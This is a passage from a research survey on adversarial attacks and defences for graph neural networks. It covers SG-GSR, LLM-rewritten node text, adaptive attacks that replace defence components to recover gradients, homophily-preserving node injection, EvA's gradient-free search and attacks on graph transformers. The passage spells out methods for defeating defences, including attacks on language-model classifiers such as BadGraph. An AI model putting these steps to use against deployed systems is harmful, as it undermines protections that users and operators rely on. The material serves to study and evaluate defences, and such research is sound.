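| SG-GSR | 85.5% | 83.1% | 67.6% |

SLAPS shows the effect of feature noise most clearly. It does not use the original links, so Metattack barely affected it, and its later fall of 26 points is due to the noise alone. Pro-GNN lost 23 points and RSGNN lost 16. SuperGAT, which has no defence, lost only 6 and finished ahead of five of the defences, so a defender with noisy features would have done better with no defence than with any of those five.

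SG-GSR came first in both attacked conditions, but it lost 15.5 points when the noise was added, almost as many as RSGNN. Its lead over RSGNN was 1.3 points before the noise and 1.9 after it, and the two methods' standard deviations in the noisy condition were 1.4 and 2.1 points. The experiment is good evidence that all these defences, including SG-GSR, need reasonably clean features.

The noise is much larger than the features. A paper that uses 20 of Cora's 1,433 words has a feature vector of 20 ones and 1,413 zeros, with length √20 ≈ 4.5, while the noise vector has a length of about 0.5 × √1433 ≈ 19. Two such papers that share five words have a cosine similarity of 0.25. Adding noise to both lowers the expected similarity to about 0.01, with a random error about twice as large, so the similarity is of little use to a filter in deciding whether the papers belong together.

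But the noise is also random, whereas an attacker would choose words typical of the wrong class. Random errors tend to cancel out when a GNN averages over many neighbours, which may be why SG-GSR lost only 2 points on a graph of Amazon products with about 36 links each, but 22 points on Pubmed, where papers have between four and five. The test is therefore not a worst case. It is also unrealistic, since no fake review changes every word count at once or makes some of them negative.

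### Heavier attacks on links

GEN and CoGSL also rely on the graph's structure, so they work well only when attacks on links are moderate. On Cora, both lost about 17 points when Metattack changed 25% of the links.

The results on other graphs are less clear. On Citeseer, GEN lost 3.6 points and CoGSL lost 4.6 under the same budget. STABLE also uses structure but lost only 6 points on Cora. It first removes suspicious links by comparing features, which may explain both this result and its loss of 27 points once the features were noisy. A defence that uses structure can still withstand heavy attack, depending on whether it can first remove enough of the fake links using something else, usually the features.

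### Finding clean links inside the attacked graph

SG-GSR looks for a trustworthy set of links within the attacked graph and learns from those. SuperGAT, its starting point, computes a score e for every link from the representations of the two nodes and turns the scores into weights for message passing. It also trains the scores to distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones, with the loss

$$L_E=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\log\phi_{ij}-\frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E^-}\log(1-\phi_{ij})$$

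Here E is the set of links in the graph, E⁻ is a random sample of unlinked pairs, and φᵢⱼ is the link probability that the model derives from the score eᵢⱼ. On an attacked graph, E includes fake links, so this loss trains the model to give them high weights. SG-GSR replaces E with a smaller set of links that should be mostly genuine.

To choose this set, SG-GSR scores each link in two ways. The feature score is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. The structure score compares the nodes' vectors from node2vec, an algorithm that gives similar vectors to nodes that tend to appear on the same random walks through the graph. SG-GSR selects a fixed fraction of links with the highest feature scores and a fixed fraction with the highest structure scores, then keeps the links in both groups. If both fractions are 70%, between 40% and 70% of all links survive.

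This selection also removes many genuine links, so SG-GSR adds new ones. Its candidates are links from each node to the nodes most similar to it by features and by node2vec vectors (five of each on Cora). It adds the candidates whose two ends have the most similar predicted class probabilities. On Cora under Metattack, the selection kept half of the links, and SG-GSR then added up to 1.8 new links for each one kept.

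The last step deals with nodes that have few links. Well-connected nodes dominate the selected set, so a single loss over all links would mostly reflect them. SG-GSR sorts nodes into low, middle and high degree, which gives six kinds of link depending on the groups of the two nodes. It averages the loss within each kind and adds the averages, so a kind with 100 links counts as much as one with 2,000. After training, SG-GSR runs on the whole attacked graph, where the fake links are still present but should have weights close to zero.

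In et al. added these parts one at a time to see what each contributed on Cora. Their result for the complete method under Metattack differs slightly from the one in the main comparison.

| Version | Metattack | Metattack and noise |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 62.6% | 56.5% |
| With selected links | 80.6% | 58.6% |
| With selected links and random additions | 78.0% | 49.9% |
| With selected links and chosen additions | 82.1% | 64.3% |
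| With degree groups as well | 83.4% | 67.6% |

Against Metattack alone, selecting links produced 18 of the 21 points of accuracy gained. With noisy features, it produced only 2 of the 11 points gained, while the chosen additions contributed about 6 and the degree groups about 3. Under noise, the degree groups helped nodes with few links more, raising accuracy by 4.4 points for low-degree nodes and 2.3 for high-degree nodes.

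### Why a clean sub-graph is an assumption

SG-GSR needs the attacked graph to contain a mostly genuine set of links that its scores can identify, though it does not need a clean graph from outside. On Cora, In and colleagues kept the half of the links joining nodes with the most similar features. Of these links, 96% were genuine under Metattack alone, but only 88% were when the features were also noisy.

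A purity of 88% is only 8 percentage points better than a random selection would achieve if all of Metattack's changes were insertions, because a fifth of the links in the attacked graph would then be fake. On that estimate, the noise halved the benefit of selecting links, from 16 points to 8. It also tripled the share of fake links among those selected, from 4% to 12%, and SG-GSR uses the selected links as examples of genuine ones during training.

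The structure score is supposed to compensate when features are unreliable, and purity did rise as In and colleagues made the structural filter stricter. However, their settings for the main experiments seldom combined the two filters. In the Metattack comparison, both filters were active in only two of the nine attacked conditions across five graphs. On Cora and Citeseer, the structural filter let every link through, even when the features were noisy. On Pubmed with noise, the feature filter was inactive instead.

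On Pubmed under Metattack, removing the feature filter reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 83.8%. With noisy features, removing the structural filter reduced accuracy from 66.0% to 64.4%. The best evidence for the structure score comes from Polblogs, which has no features to compare. SG-GSR reached 87.8% there under Metattack, compared with 79.6% for SuperGAT.

An attacker can influence the structure score too, because node2vec runs on the attacked graph. Every fake link puts its two ends next to each other on some walks. An account that reviews ten unconnected products links them all to one another, and such a tight cluster would probably get high structure scores. Metattack isn't specifically designed to build such clusters, so experiments with it provide little evidence about this risk.

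In and colleagues found further support for the idea of a clean sub-graph, at least when features are clean. They trained a GCN on the links selected from the attacked Cora graph, then applied it to the original graph. It reached 81.5%, close to the 83.8% of a GCN trained on the original graph and far above the 43.2% of one trained on the attacked graph, so the selected links preserved most of what a GCN needs.

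SG-GSR also relies on homophily, as well as on the labels, when it adds links between nodes with the same predicted class. When In and colleagues replaced 30% of Cora's training labels with wrong ones, a version of the method reached 76.5%. Choosing the added links by predicted class alone gave 76.0%, so the other two criteria helped only slightly.

### Limits of the comparison

In and colleagues tuned six settings of SG-GSR separately for each graph and attack condition. On Cora, for example, the feature filter kept all links when there was no attack, half under Metattack and 70% when there was noise. This can be fair, since a defender with enough reliable labels could also tune a method on the attacked graph. But Pro-GNN ran with its published settings, which put it at a disadvantage. When In and colleagues varied several of SG-GSR's settings on Cora under Metattack, it still beat RSGNN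 at almost every value, so careful tuning is unlikely to explain its whole lead there.

In and colleagues also ran a separate test in which Nettack made five changes for each target node before they added the noise. SG-GSR did best on Cora with 72.7%, followed by RSGNN with 71.9%. On Pubmed, SG-GSR reached 75.8%, behind RSGNN and two other defences, the best of which reached 78.1%.

A more important limitation is that Metattack, Nettack and the fraud simulations that In and colleagues ran on two shopping graphs are not tailored to SG-GSR. An attacker who knew how SG-GSR works could look for fake links that score well on both features and structure, and SG-GSR would then learn to treat them as genuine.

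### When the features are text

Random noise only roughly approximates manipulated text. In many graphs, each node has a document, such as an abstract, a user profile or a product description. A GNN needs an encoder to turn this text into numbers, while a language model can take the text of a node and its neighbours directly as input. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on ten graphs of papers, Wikipedia articles, social media users and products.

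Lei and colleagues attacked links and text separately. For evasion, PGD or a method related to PR-BCD changed 20% of the links, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote the text of 40% of the test nodes. For poisoning, a simple heuristic changed 30% of the links, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote the text of 80% of the training nodes. They used inductive learning for evasion and transductive learning for poisoning to rule out defences that memorise the clean graph.

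The instructions to GPT-4o-mini gave the node's true class and its neighbours' classes, and required a text of similar length that did not fit the true class or, where possible, the neighbours' classes. The attack is therefore far more deliberate than random noise, and anyone who saw only the new text would assign the node to a different class. Keeping the original class as the correct answer is right only if the links are better evidence than the text.

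The next table shows accuracy on Cora under evasion, with weaker versions of the attacks for comparison. GCN and GNNGuard use RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as their encoder. For SFT-neighbor, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on prompts that contain the text of a node and up to six of its neighbours. LLaGA gives a language model numerical summaries of the neighbourhood instead.

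| Model | No attack | 10% of links | 20% of links | 20% of texts | 40% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 77.2% | 73.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| GNNGuard | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 68.1% | 51.9% |
| LLaGA | 86.3% | 78.4% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| SFT-neighbor | 88.3% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 75.7% |

The attacks on links did not affect GNNGuard, but its accuracy fell sharply when the text changed. If accuracy on the 60% of papers that kept their original text did not change, GNNGuard classified about 4% of the rewritten papers correctly, compared with about 71% for the GCN. Once a paper's text is false, its real neighbours look dissimilar to it, so GNNGuard cuts the links that could have corrected the mistake.

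Lei and colleagues call this pattern a trade-off between robustness to text attacks and robustness to link attacks. They also produced it deliberately by adding a similarity filter to the two language-model methods. On Cora, the filter raised LLaGA's accuracy under link attacks from 75.2% to 81.9%, but lowered it under text attacks from 81.7% to 52.2%. With the filter, SFT-neighbor gained 2 points under link attacks and lost 22 under text attacks. These comparisons are more informative than comparisons between unrelated models because the two versions of each method differ mainly in the filter.

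The loss of accuracy also depends on the graph. SFT-neighbor lost only 0.4 points on Pubmed when the links changed, because abstracts alone are enough to classify most of its papers. It lost 6 points on Photo, a graph of photography products where neighbours are more useful. Link attacks also reduced GNNGuard's accuracy on Photo, from 83.1% to 69.1% when 10% of the links changed and to 63.0% at 20%.

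### The choice of encoder

Most early tests of GNNGuard used word counts as features. With word counts on Cora, Lei and colleagues measured 67.2% accuracy under link attacks and 76.8% under text attacks. With RoBERTa, accuracy was 83.6% under link attacks and 51.9% under text attacks. RoBERTa's representations separate links within a class from links between classes more clearly, so GNNGuard's filter detects fake links better but depends more on unaltered text. On Citeseer, text attacks reduced GNNGuard's accuracy to below 40% with either encoder.

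Some attacks work only if the attacker knows the defender's text encoder. TextFooler, which changes individual words while trying to preserve the meaning, reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 57.3% when both attacker and defender used the MiniLM encoder. When the defender used RoBERTa, the GCN still reached 87.4%, almost the same as without an attack. Attacks that inject nodes with their own text show a similar pattern. One designed against word counts reduced a GCN's accuracy from 86.0% to 59.3% when the defender used them, but only from 87.8% to 85.4% when the defender used RoBERTa. Defenders who benefit from such a mismatch assume that the attacker does not know their encoder.

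### Corrupted training text

On Cora, rewriting 80% of the training texts barely changed the GCN's score, which was 84.0% on clean data and 84.3% after the rewriting. SFT-neighbor fell from 79.4% to 72.4% on Cora and from 72.0% to 46.4% on Citeseer. Lei and colleagues conclude that language-model methods depend heavily on good training text, whereas a GNN can still learn from the neighbours' text. However, this dependence varies by dataset, as SFT-neighbor lost less than a point on Pubmed.

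They also describe GNNs, including robust ones, as remarkably resistant to this attack. GNNGuard on Citeseer is a clear exception. Its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 18.0%, about the level of random guessing among six classes, while the ordinary GCN's accuracy was still 68.7%.

The results for poisoned links are harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues left Metattack out of the main comparison, partly because it could not handle large graphs and partly because it did less damage to models that used validation data. On Cora, a GCN that used validation data kept 77.9% accuracy under Metattack and 70.3% under the heuristic attack that replaced it. But on Citeseer, the heuristic attack left a GCN with RoBERTa slightly more accurate than before the attack. Lei and colleagues rank models by average position across graphs, so these rankings partly reflect ordinary accuracy rather than robustness.

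Two papers also compare text attacks across models. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tests models on graphs they were not trained on. Text attacks reduced the accuracy of two types of language-model method by 21% and 20% in relative terms, compared with 8% for GNN-based predictors. Methods built on stronger language models were more vulnerable, possibly because they rely more on the meaning of the text. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) examines GNNs whose features come from language models. These GNNs were more robust to text poisoning than the baseline GNN, whose largest relative drop was 7.9% under text poisoning and 15.5% under Metattack. Using a language model to encode text for a GNN therefore seems less risky than letting it make the prediction, at least when an attacker poisons the training text.

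### Detecting which part is false

Lei and colleagues designed SFT-auto to avoid the trade-off by choosing for each node whether to discount the text or the links. It fine-tunes the same language model on three kinds of example. The first are ordinary nodes. The second have text taken from a node of a different class and are labelled "text_attacked" instead of with a class. The third have no text, so the model has to infer the class from the neighbours.

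When SFT-auto classifies a new node, it first checks whether the node's text looks false. If so, it discards the text and uses only the neighbours. Otherwise, it compares the node with its neighbours. If at least half of them have a cosine similarity to the node below 0.5, it treats the links as suspect, keeps the node's own text and removes the dissimilar neighbours.

| Graph | SFT-neighbor: no attack | Links | Text | SFT-auto: no attack | Links | Text |
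|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.3% | 82.4% | 75.7% | 83.3% | 82.6% | 76.8% |
| Citeseer | 76.2% | 71.5% | 43.8% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| Pubmed | 95.1% | 94.7% | 72.3% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 77.9% |
| WikiCS | 87.8% | 86.0% | 51.5% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% |
| Photo | 87.5% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 84.6% | 84.0% | 78.0% |

SFT-auto greatly improved accuracy under text attacks on Citeseer, Photo and WikiCS (a graph of Wikipedia articles). On Cora, it gained only one point under text attacks and lost 5 points without an attack. Its 83.3% accuracy on Cora without an attack was almost the same as the 83.0% that the fine-tuned model achieved without seeing any neighbours, so it had lost nearly all the benefit of the graph. A likely reason is false alarms, since genuine neighbours can have dissimilar texts. An ordinary GCN with RoBERTa also did better than SFT-auto under text attacks on four of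 the eight graphs where Lei and colleagues tested both.

The link-attack figures call for some caution because two of Lei and colleagues' tables give the same results for different methods. For Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and WikiCS, the numbers for SFT-auto in one table match those for SFT-neighbor in the other to two decimal places, so one of the tables must contain a labelling mistake. The improvement under text attacks does not depend on these figures.

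SFT-auto assumes that its training examples are mostly genuine, and Lei and colleagues report no poisoning results for it. The adaptive attacks in their paper target other methods. SFT-auto also recognises false text partly by its mismatch with the node's neighbours, and false links by their mismatch with the text, so each check needs the other source to be reliable.

An attacker who can change both the text and the links could make both indicate the wrong class. The attacker could rewrite the garden hose's description as that of a dog toy and link it to dog leads, leaving no mismatch to detect. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) introduces BadGraph, an attack that changes text and links together, though its tests cover other models. For one GNN, changing only the text lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 84.4%, and changing only the links lowered it to 77.0%. The combined attack lowered it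 to 63.0%, a drop more than twice the sum of the other two. On Cora, BadGraph also reduced the accuracy of the language model DeepSeek by 76.3%.

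## Attacks designed against a specific defence

Most of the attacks in the previous section did not take the defence into account. For example, In and colleagues tested SG-GSR with Metattack, which computes its changes on a simple GCN. An attack like this, computed on one model and applied to another, is called a transfer attack. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including its filters, training procedure and weights. Many defences that looked strong against transfer attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

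### Why transfer attacks overstate robustness

Let acc(f, G̃) be the share of test nodes that a defended model f classifies correctly on the graph G̃. As before, B(G) contains every graph the attacker can make within the budget. A transfer attack searches B(G) for a graph that harms some other model, usually an undefended GCN. If it settles on the graph G_T, then

$$\min_{\tilde G\in B(G)}\text{acc}(f,\tilde G)\ \le\ \text{acc}(f,G_T)$$

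The left side is f's accuracy under the worst possible attack. G_T is only one of the graphs in B(G), so f's accuracy on it cannot be lower than the worst case. Any error therefore makes the defence look more robust than it is. An adaptive attack also gives only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, but it searches for a graph that lowers f's accuracy.

The error can be large even if the attacker finds the best possible attack on the other model. Suppose that in an ordinary GCN, a link to the dog lead would lower the garden hose's score by 3 and a link to the dog shower would lower it by 2. An attacker who can add one link and uses that GCN to choose it will pick the dog lead. Jaccard-GCN deletes this link because the two products share no words, so the test shows no damage. An attacker who knew about the filter would pick the dog shower.

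Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem earlier. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images in 2017, and that a year later Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences could be broken because they relied on gradient masking. Attackers use the gradient to work out how a tiny change to the input would affect the loss. Many graph defences contain steps, such as rounding inputs or applying a hard threshold, that can cancel the effect of a tiny change. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The attack therefore misses larger changes that could still do harm, and the model looks robust.

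### Seven defences, chosen in advance

In a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven of the 49 defences they had surveyed: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, the Soft Median and RGCN, which represents each node by a normal distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance. They favoured defences with many citations and public code, and the seven cover most of the groups in the survey. They chose them before running any experiments and reported the results for all seven, so they could not have picked only the defences that failed. They left out adversarial training, so their results do not show how well it withstands such attacks.

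"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" tested seven defences on five random splits each of Cora-ML and Citeseer, using global and targeted attacks made either before or after training. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the links. Targeted attacks were tested on 120 nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 links, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target node had links. The attacks changed only links because only one of the defences' original papers discussed changes to features.

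Many of the defences did badly with their published settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore tuned each one to resist adaptive attacks better without losing accuracy on the clean graph, and did the same for the undefended GCN. For each budget, they then kept the most damaging attack they had found, even if it was made for another model.

The comparison attack was transferred from an ordinary GCN, using Nettack for all targeted attacks. For global attacks, it used whichever of several algorithms harmed the GCN most, which made it somewhat stronger than the tests in most earlier papers. The adaptive result is the best of many attempts on the defence itself, so part of the difference between adaptive and transfer attacks still comes from more searching rather than from knowledge of the defence.

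### Building an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a six-step method: understand the defence, probe it for obvious weaknesses, launch a gradient-based attack, fix any problems with the gradients, choose a better loss, and tune the attack.

An attacker who understands a defence knows what the attack has to get around. If the defence filters links, the attacker can search only among links that would pass the filter. If it adds terms to the training loss, the attacker can add the same terms to the attack's loss. A simple attack may then be enough. One brute-force attack tries every possible link flip, makes the most harmful one and repeats. It needs no gradients, and in one study it was usually the strongest attack on single nodes.

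They recommend starting with a fast gradient-based attack that computes the gradient once and flips the links with the largest gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower but stronger. An attack on a poisoning defence should usually differentiate through the whole training run, as Metattack does.

To get useful gradients, an attacker may replace a component of the defence with a smoother one or remove it. The attacker does this only while searching for an attack, and the final test uses the complete defence. A poor replacement can therefore weaken the attack, but it cannot make the defence look worse than it is.

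An attack that uses cross-entropy, the usual loss, wastes changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies. For a single target, a better loss is the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. For global attacks, a bounded version of this gap avoids the waste. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent could make Metattack stronger.

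### Replacing an unstable component

SVD-GCN is an example of a defence with unusable gradients, because its low-rank approximation makes them very unstable. Attacks that ignore the approximation also do badly, because they waste much of their budget on links that it removes.

Write LR for the low-rank approximation and D for the matrix of the attacker's changes. During the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues made the replacement

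$$\mathrm{LR}(A+D)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{LR}(A)+D\odot W(A)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. W(A) gives every possible link a weight according to how well it fits the main patterns of the clean graph, since changes that fit these patterns are likely to survive the approximation. LR(A) and W(A) depend only on the clean graph and stay fixed, so the gradient has to pass only through D, where it is stable.

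Suppose one link would do 5 units of damage if it survived but has a weight of 0.02, while another would do 2 units and has a weight of 0.6. The attack multiplies damage by weight, which gives 0.1 and 1.2, so it selects the second link. In practice, links to nodes with many neighbours worked particularly well. Changing 2% of the links reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%.

Entezari and colleagues had attacked SVD-GCN themselves with LowBlow and concluded that unnoticeable attacks could not defeat it. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that LowBlow produces a dense matrix with fractional links, which breaks the usual rules for an attack, and still does less damage than their own attack. That attack shows that a small number of ordinary link changes can defeat the defence. It does not directly refute the claim about attacks that preserve the degree distribution, because its only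 constraint was the budget.

Pro-GNN took more trial and error to attack. Attacks computed on one trained copy worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed, so Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked several copies trained with different seeds. They dropped the nuclear norm from these copies because it was slow and had no usable gradient, and they started the search from a strong attack on a GCN.

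A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it first.

### Relative area under the curve

Accuracy at a single budget can mislead, because one defence may do better at 2% and another at 5%. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the budget and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks they needed a place to stop, since accuracy keeps falling at budgets that are unreasonably large. They stopped where the model became only as accurate as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that sees the node features but no links. Beyond that point, a defender would do better to discard the graph. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

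$$\text{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

where c(b) is the accuracy under the strongest attack with budget b, a_MLP is the accuracy of the MLP, and b₀ is the budget at which the two meet. Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the result so that the MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%.

Suppose the MLP's accuracy is 70% and a defended model starts at 85%. Under a transfer attack, the model loses 1.5 points for each 1% of links changed, so it reaches 70% at a budget of 10%. The area between its accuracy curve and the MLP's is a triangle of 10 × 15 / 2 = 75. Under an adaptive attack, the model loses 2.5 points for each 1%, so it reaches 70% at a budget of 6% and the area is 6 × 15 / 2 = 45. If the tests go up to a budget of 15%, a model that stays at 100% accuracy has an area of 15 × 30 = 450, so the RAUC is 16.7% under the transfer attack and 10%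 under the adaptive attack.

That is a relative drop of 40%, although accuracy at a 5% budget falls only from 77.5% to 72.5%. The measure also depends on the MLP. If features alone classify most nodes correctly, the area starts small, and a modest loss of accuracy produces a large relative drop.

For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the ordinary area under the curve, because these attacks made the model misclassify nearly every targeted node before the budget ran out.

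### How the defences fared

Compared with transfer attacks, adaptive attacks reduced the area by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their original papers reported.

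The results also depended on the graph. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora-ML. Researchers had developed most of the defences on these two graphs, so Mujkanovic and colleagues wondered whether the defences might be even less robust on others. They found no sign that robustness reduces accuracy, since the models that were most accurate on the clean graph also tended to resist global attacks best.

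Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median, while adding links to well-connected nodes worked best against SVD-GCN. Deletion probably works well against GNNGuard partly because it can ignore a fake link but cannot restore a missing one. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that no single altered graph is likely to defeat every defence.

These results are still upper bounds on robustness, and some are looser than others. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested targeted poisoning only by reusing the perturbed graphs from their evasion attacks, so an attack designed for poisoning might do more harm.

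### A shared set of attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs that their attacks produced as a "unit test", named after the automatic checks that programmers run on new code. Researchers can run a new defence on each graph without designing an attack. If the defence loses its advantage on even one graph, it is not robust in the worst case. The test catches some weak defences because attacks often transfer between models, and the attacks made for Pro-GNN transferred especially well.

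Passing is weak evidence that a defence is robust, because every graph in the set comes from an attack on some other model. In the study's comparison of global attacks on Cora-ML, the attack designed for a model was the most damaging in 15 of 16 cases. If the set did not include the graphs made for SVD-GCN, that defence would partly pass, even though the adaptive attack designed for it defeats it. The graphs are also fixed, so researchers can tune a defence until it passes, whereas a real attacker could respond to the changes. The TUM Data Analytics and Machine Learning Group, which hosts the project's page, describes the set as offering "a first glance at a model's robustness".

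### Injected nodes that fit in

An attacker can also target an assumption that many defences share, without knowing which defence they face. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) targeted homophily in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. They first proved that, against a simplified GNN with no defence, injecting nodes can do at least as much damage as modifying links, without a larger budget. An attacker who could harm node u by linking it to node v can instead inject a node linked to both, choose its features to have the same effect on u, and then adjust those features to do more damage.

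But these adjustments also make the attack easier to stop, because each one makes the injected node less like its target. Eventually, a filter that cuts links between dissimilar nodes disconnects it. Chen and colleagues proved that such a filter makes injection less harmful than modification, assuming idealised features that depend only on a node's class.

Their solution, the harmonious adversarial objective, rewards the attack for preserving homophily:

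$$\min_{G'}\ \ell(G')-\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}\text{sim}\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big)$$

Here ℓ is low when the model makes many mistakes, V_atk is the set of injected nodes, and sim is the similarity between an injected node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. The constant λ sets the weight given to similarity. In the product graph, an attacker might list a fake dog product whose reviews also mention taps and watering, so that its link to the garden hose passes the filter.

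Chen and colleagues tested the idea on six graphs with 38 defence models. They attacked the models after training and designed the attacks using an ordinary GCN, without access to the defended model's design or weights. Each figure in the table is the accuracy of the most accurate model in its group under global attacks on Cora. The reinforced defences add layer normalisation, adversarial training or both.

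| Injection method | Similarity filters: ordinary attack | Similarity filters: harmonious attack | Reinforced defences: ordinary attack | Reinforced defences: harmonious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The best similarity filter reached 85.7% without an attack, so ordinary injection hardly affected it. With the harmonious objective, all four attacks pushed it below an MLP's 61.8%. The reinforced defences held up much better, but none of the attacks was designed to get around layer normalisation or adversarial training. Attacks with the harmonious objective did somewhat less damage to undefended models than ordinary injection did.

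### Searching without gradients

EvA, the 2025 attack that improves a population of candidate attacks, avoids gradient masking because it uses no gradients. Akhondzadeh and colleagues list several reasons why gradients can mislead even when a defence does nothing to hide them. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a link's strength, but the attacker has to add or remove the whole link, which can have the opposite effect. Two such changes may each raise the loss when made alone but lower it when made together. Because accuracy changes in jumps, gradient attacks also need a smooth substitute for it.

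EvA scores its candidates by accuracy itself, and this choice accounts for most of its improvement over a basic genetic search. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the basic search reduced accuracy to 78.9%. Improving the random changes, partly by no longer targeting nodes already flipped, lowered this to 72.5%. Scoring candidates by accuracy lowered it to 54.0% on its own, and both improvements together lowered it to 53.0%.

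EvA beat the best earlier attack by about 11% on average, but its lead varied widely between graphs and budgets. On a graph of computer products, EvA reduced accuracy to 72.9% with a 1% budget, while PR-BCD reduced it to 77.3%. With a 10% budget, they reduced it to 60.1% and 62.0%. PR-BCD was better at attacking a single node with one change, but with up to ten changes on Cora-ML, it failed on 16 nodes and EvA failed on 2.

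Many models, including some robust ones, became less accurate than an MLP at attack budgets of around 5%, while the Soft Median did so only at about 20%. This fits the earlier finding that the Soft Median keeps some of its robustness under adaptive attack, although EvA lowered its accuracy much more than PR-BCD did.

EvA adapts to a defence automatically because the defence is part of the model whose outputs it uses. Its main drawback is the number of times it has to run the model. A researcher can do this, but a real attacker who has to submit every candidate graph to someone else's system might not be able to. More computation made EvA stronger but helped PR-BCD little, so the current results may not be close to the worst case.

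Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used EvA against the certificates that randomised smoothing produces. The attack searches for changes that reduce the winning class's share of a node's vote below the level needed for a certificate, even if that class still wins. On Cora-ML, with certificates for up to three deleted links, an attack with a 5% budget reduced certified accuracy below the accuracy of an MLP. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked it on nodes with known labels would not notice the attack.

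The remaining certificates are still valid for the graph the model received, but a high share of certified nodes on a clean graph does not guarantee a high share after an attack.

EvA can also attack conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible classes that should contain the true one with a stated probability. The attack either made the sets contain the true class less often than that probability, or made them larger and therefore less useful.

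### Attacks on graph transformers

Graph transformers let every node use information from every other node, whether or not a link connects them. Many of these models take in the links through positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. Some encodings use a node's degree or the length of the shortest path between two nodes. These quantities change in jumps as links appear or disappear, so standard gradient attacks do not work.

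In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) built the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers. They replaced each component that blocked gradients with a smooth version, which had to agree with the original on every real graph, change continuously between real graphs, and not take much more time or memory.

Graphormer, one of the five attacked models, looks up a learned list of numbers for each degree. During the search for links to add, a node may have a degree of 2.3, for which no list exists. The smooth version of the model multiplies the list for degree 2 by 0.7 and the list for degree 3 by 0.3, then adds them. For shortest paths, it gives a link with probability p a length of 1/p. A link with a probability of 1 has length 1, as in the original model, while one with a probability of 0.1 has length 10 and hardly affects the paths.

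Foth and colleagues tested the models on artificial graphs, Reddit discussions and graphs of how people retweeted news stories. On the retweet graphs, the task was to recognise fake news, and the attacker could add users from other graphs as long as the result remained a valid chain of retweets. Changing 2% of the links could halve accuracy, and an ordinary GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

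On the Reddit graphs, the adaptive attack did less damage to a transformer called SAN than an attack transferred from a GCN. SAN's encodings use eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the links, and the attack has to approximate how these change, which may have made its gradients inaccurate. SAN also looked surprisingly robust on the fake-news graphs, but that could be partly because the attack on it was weak. A model that resists one adaptive attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one. Foth and colleagues also transferred attacks between the transformers and reported the best result from all their attempts.

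They then used the adaptive attacks for adversarial training, which made Graphormer much more robust but improved a GCN only slightly. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training helped GPRGNN but not a GCN. In both cases, the model that benefited could learn how much to rely on the links.

### How RGDM and GPromptShield test themselves

Researchers now often evaluate new defences with adaptive attacks, but the term covers very different tests. The tests used for two recent defences, RGDM and GPromptShield, are good examples.

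*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on the attacked graph to produce new nodes with labels and links. Existing methods such as SG-GSR then learn from the enlarged graph, which still contains the fake links. In the standard test, Metattack changes 25% of the links before the generator runs. The paper also tests two attacks that take the defence into account. In both, the attacker knows how the whole system works and can change any link in the enlarged graph, including those of the new nodes, but makes the same number of changes as in the standard test. In the second, the attack's gradients also pass through the step in which the generator chooses which links to trust. Each cell of the table gives accuracy for SG-GSR alone and then with RGDM.

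| Graph | Standard Metattack | Attack on the enlarged graph | Attack through link selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% / 79.1% | 74.8% / 77.8% | 74.5% / 76.9% |
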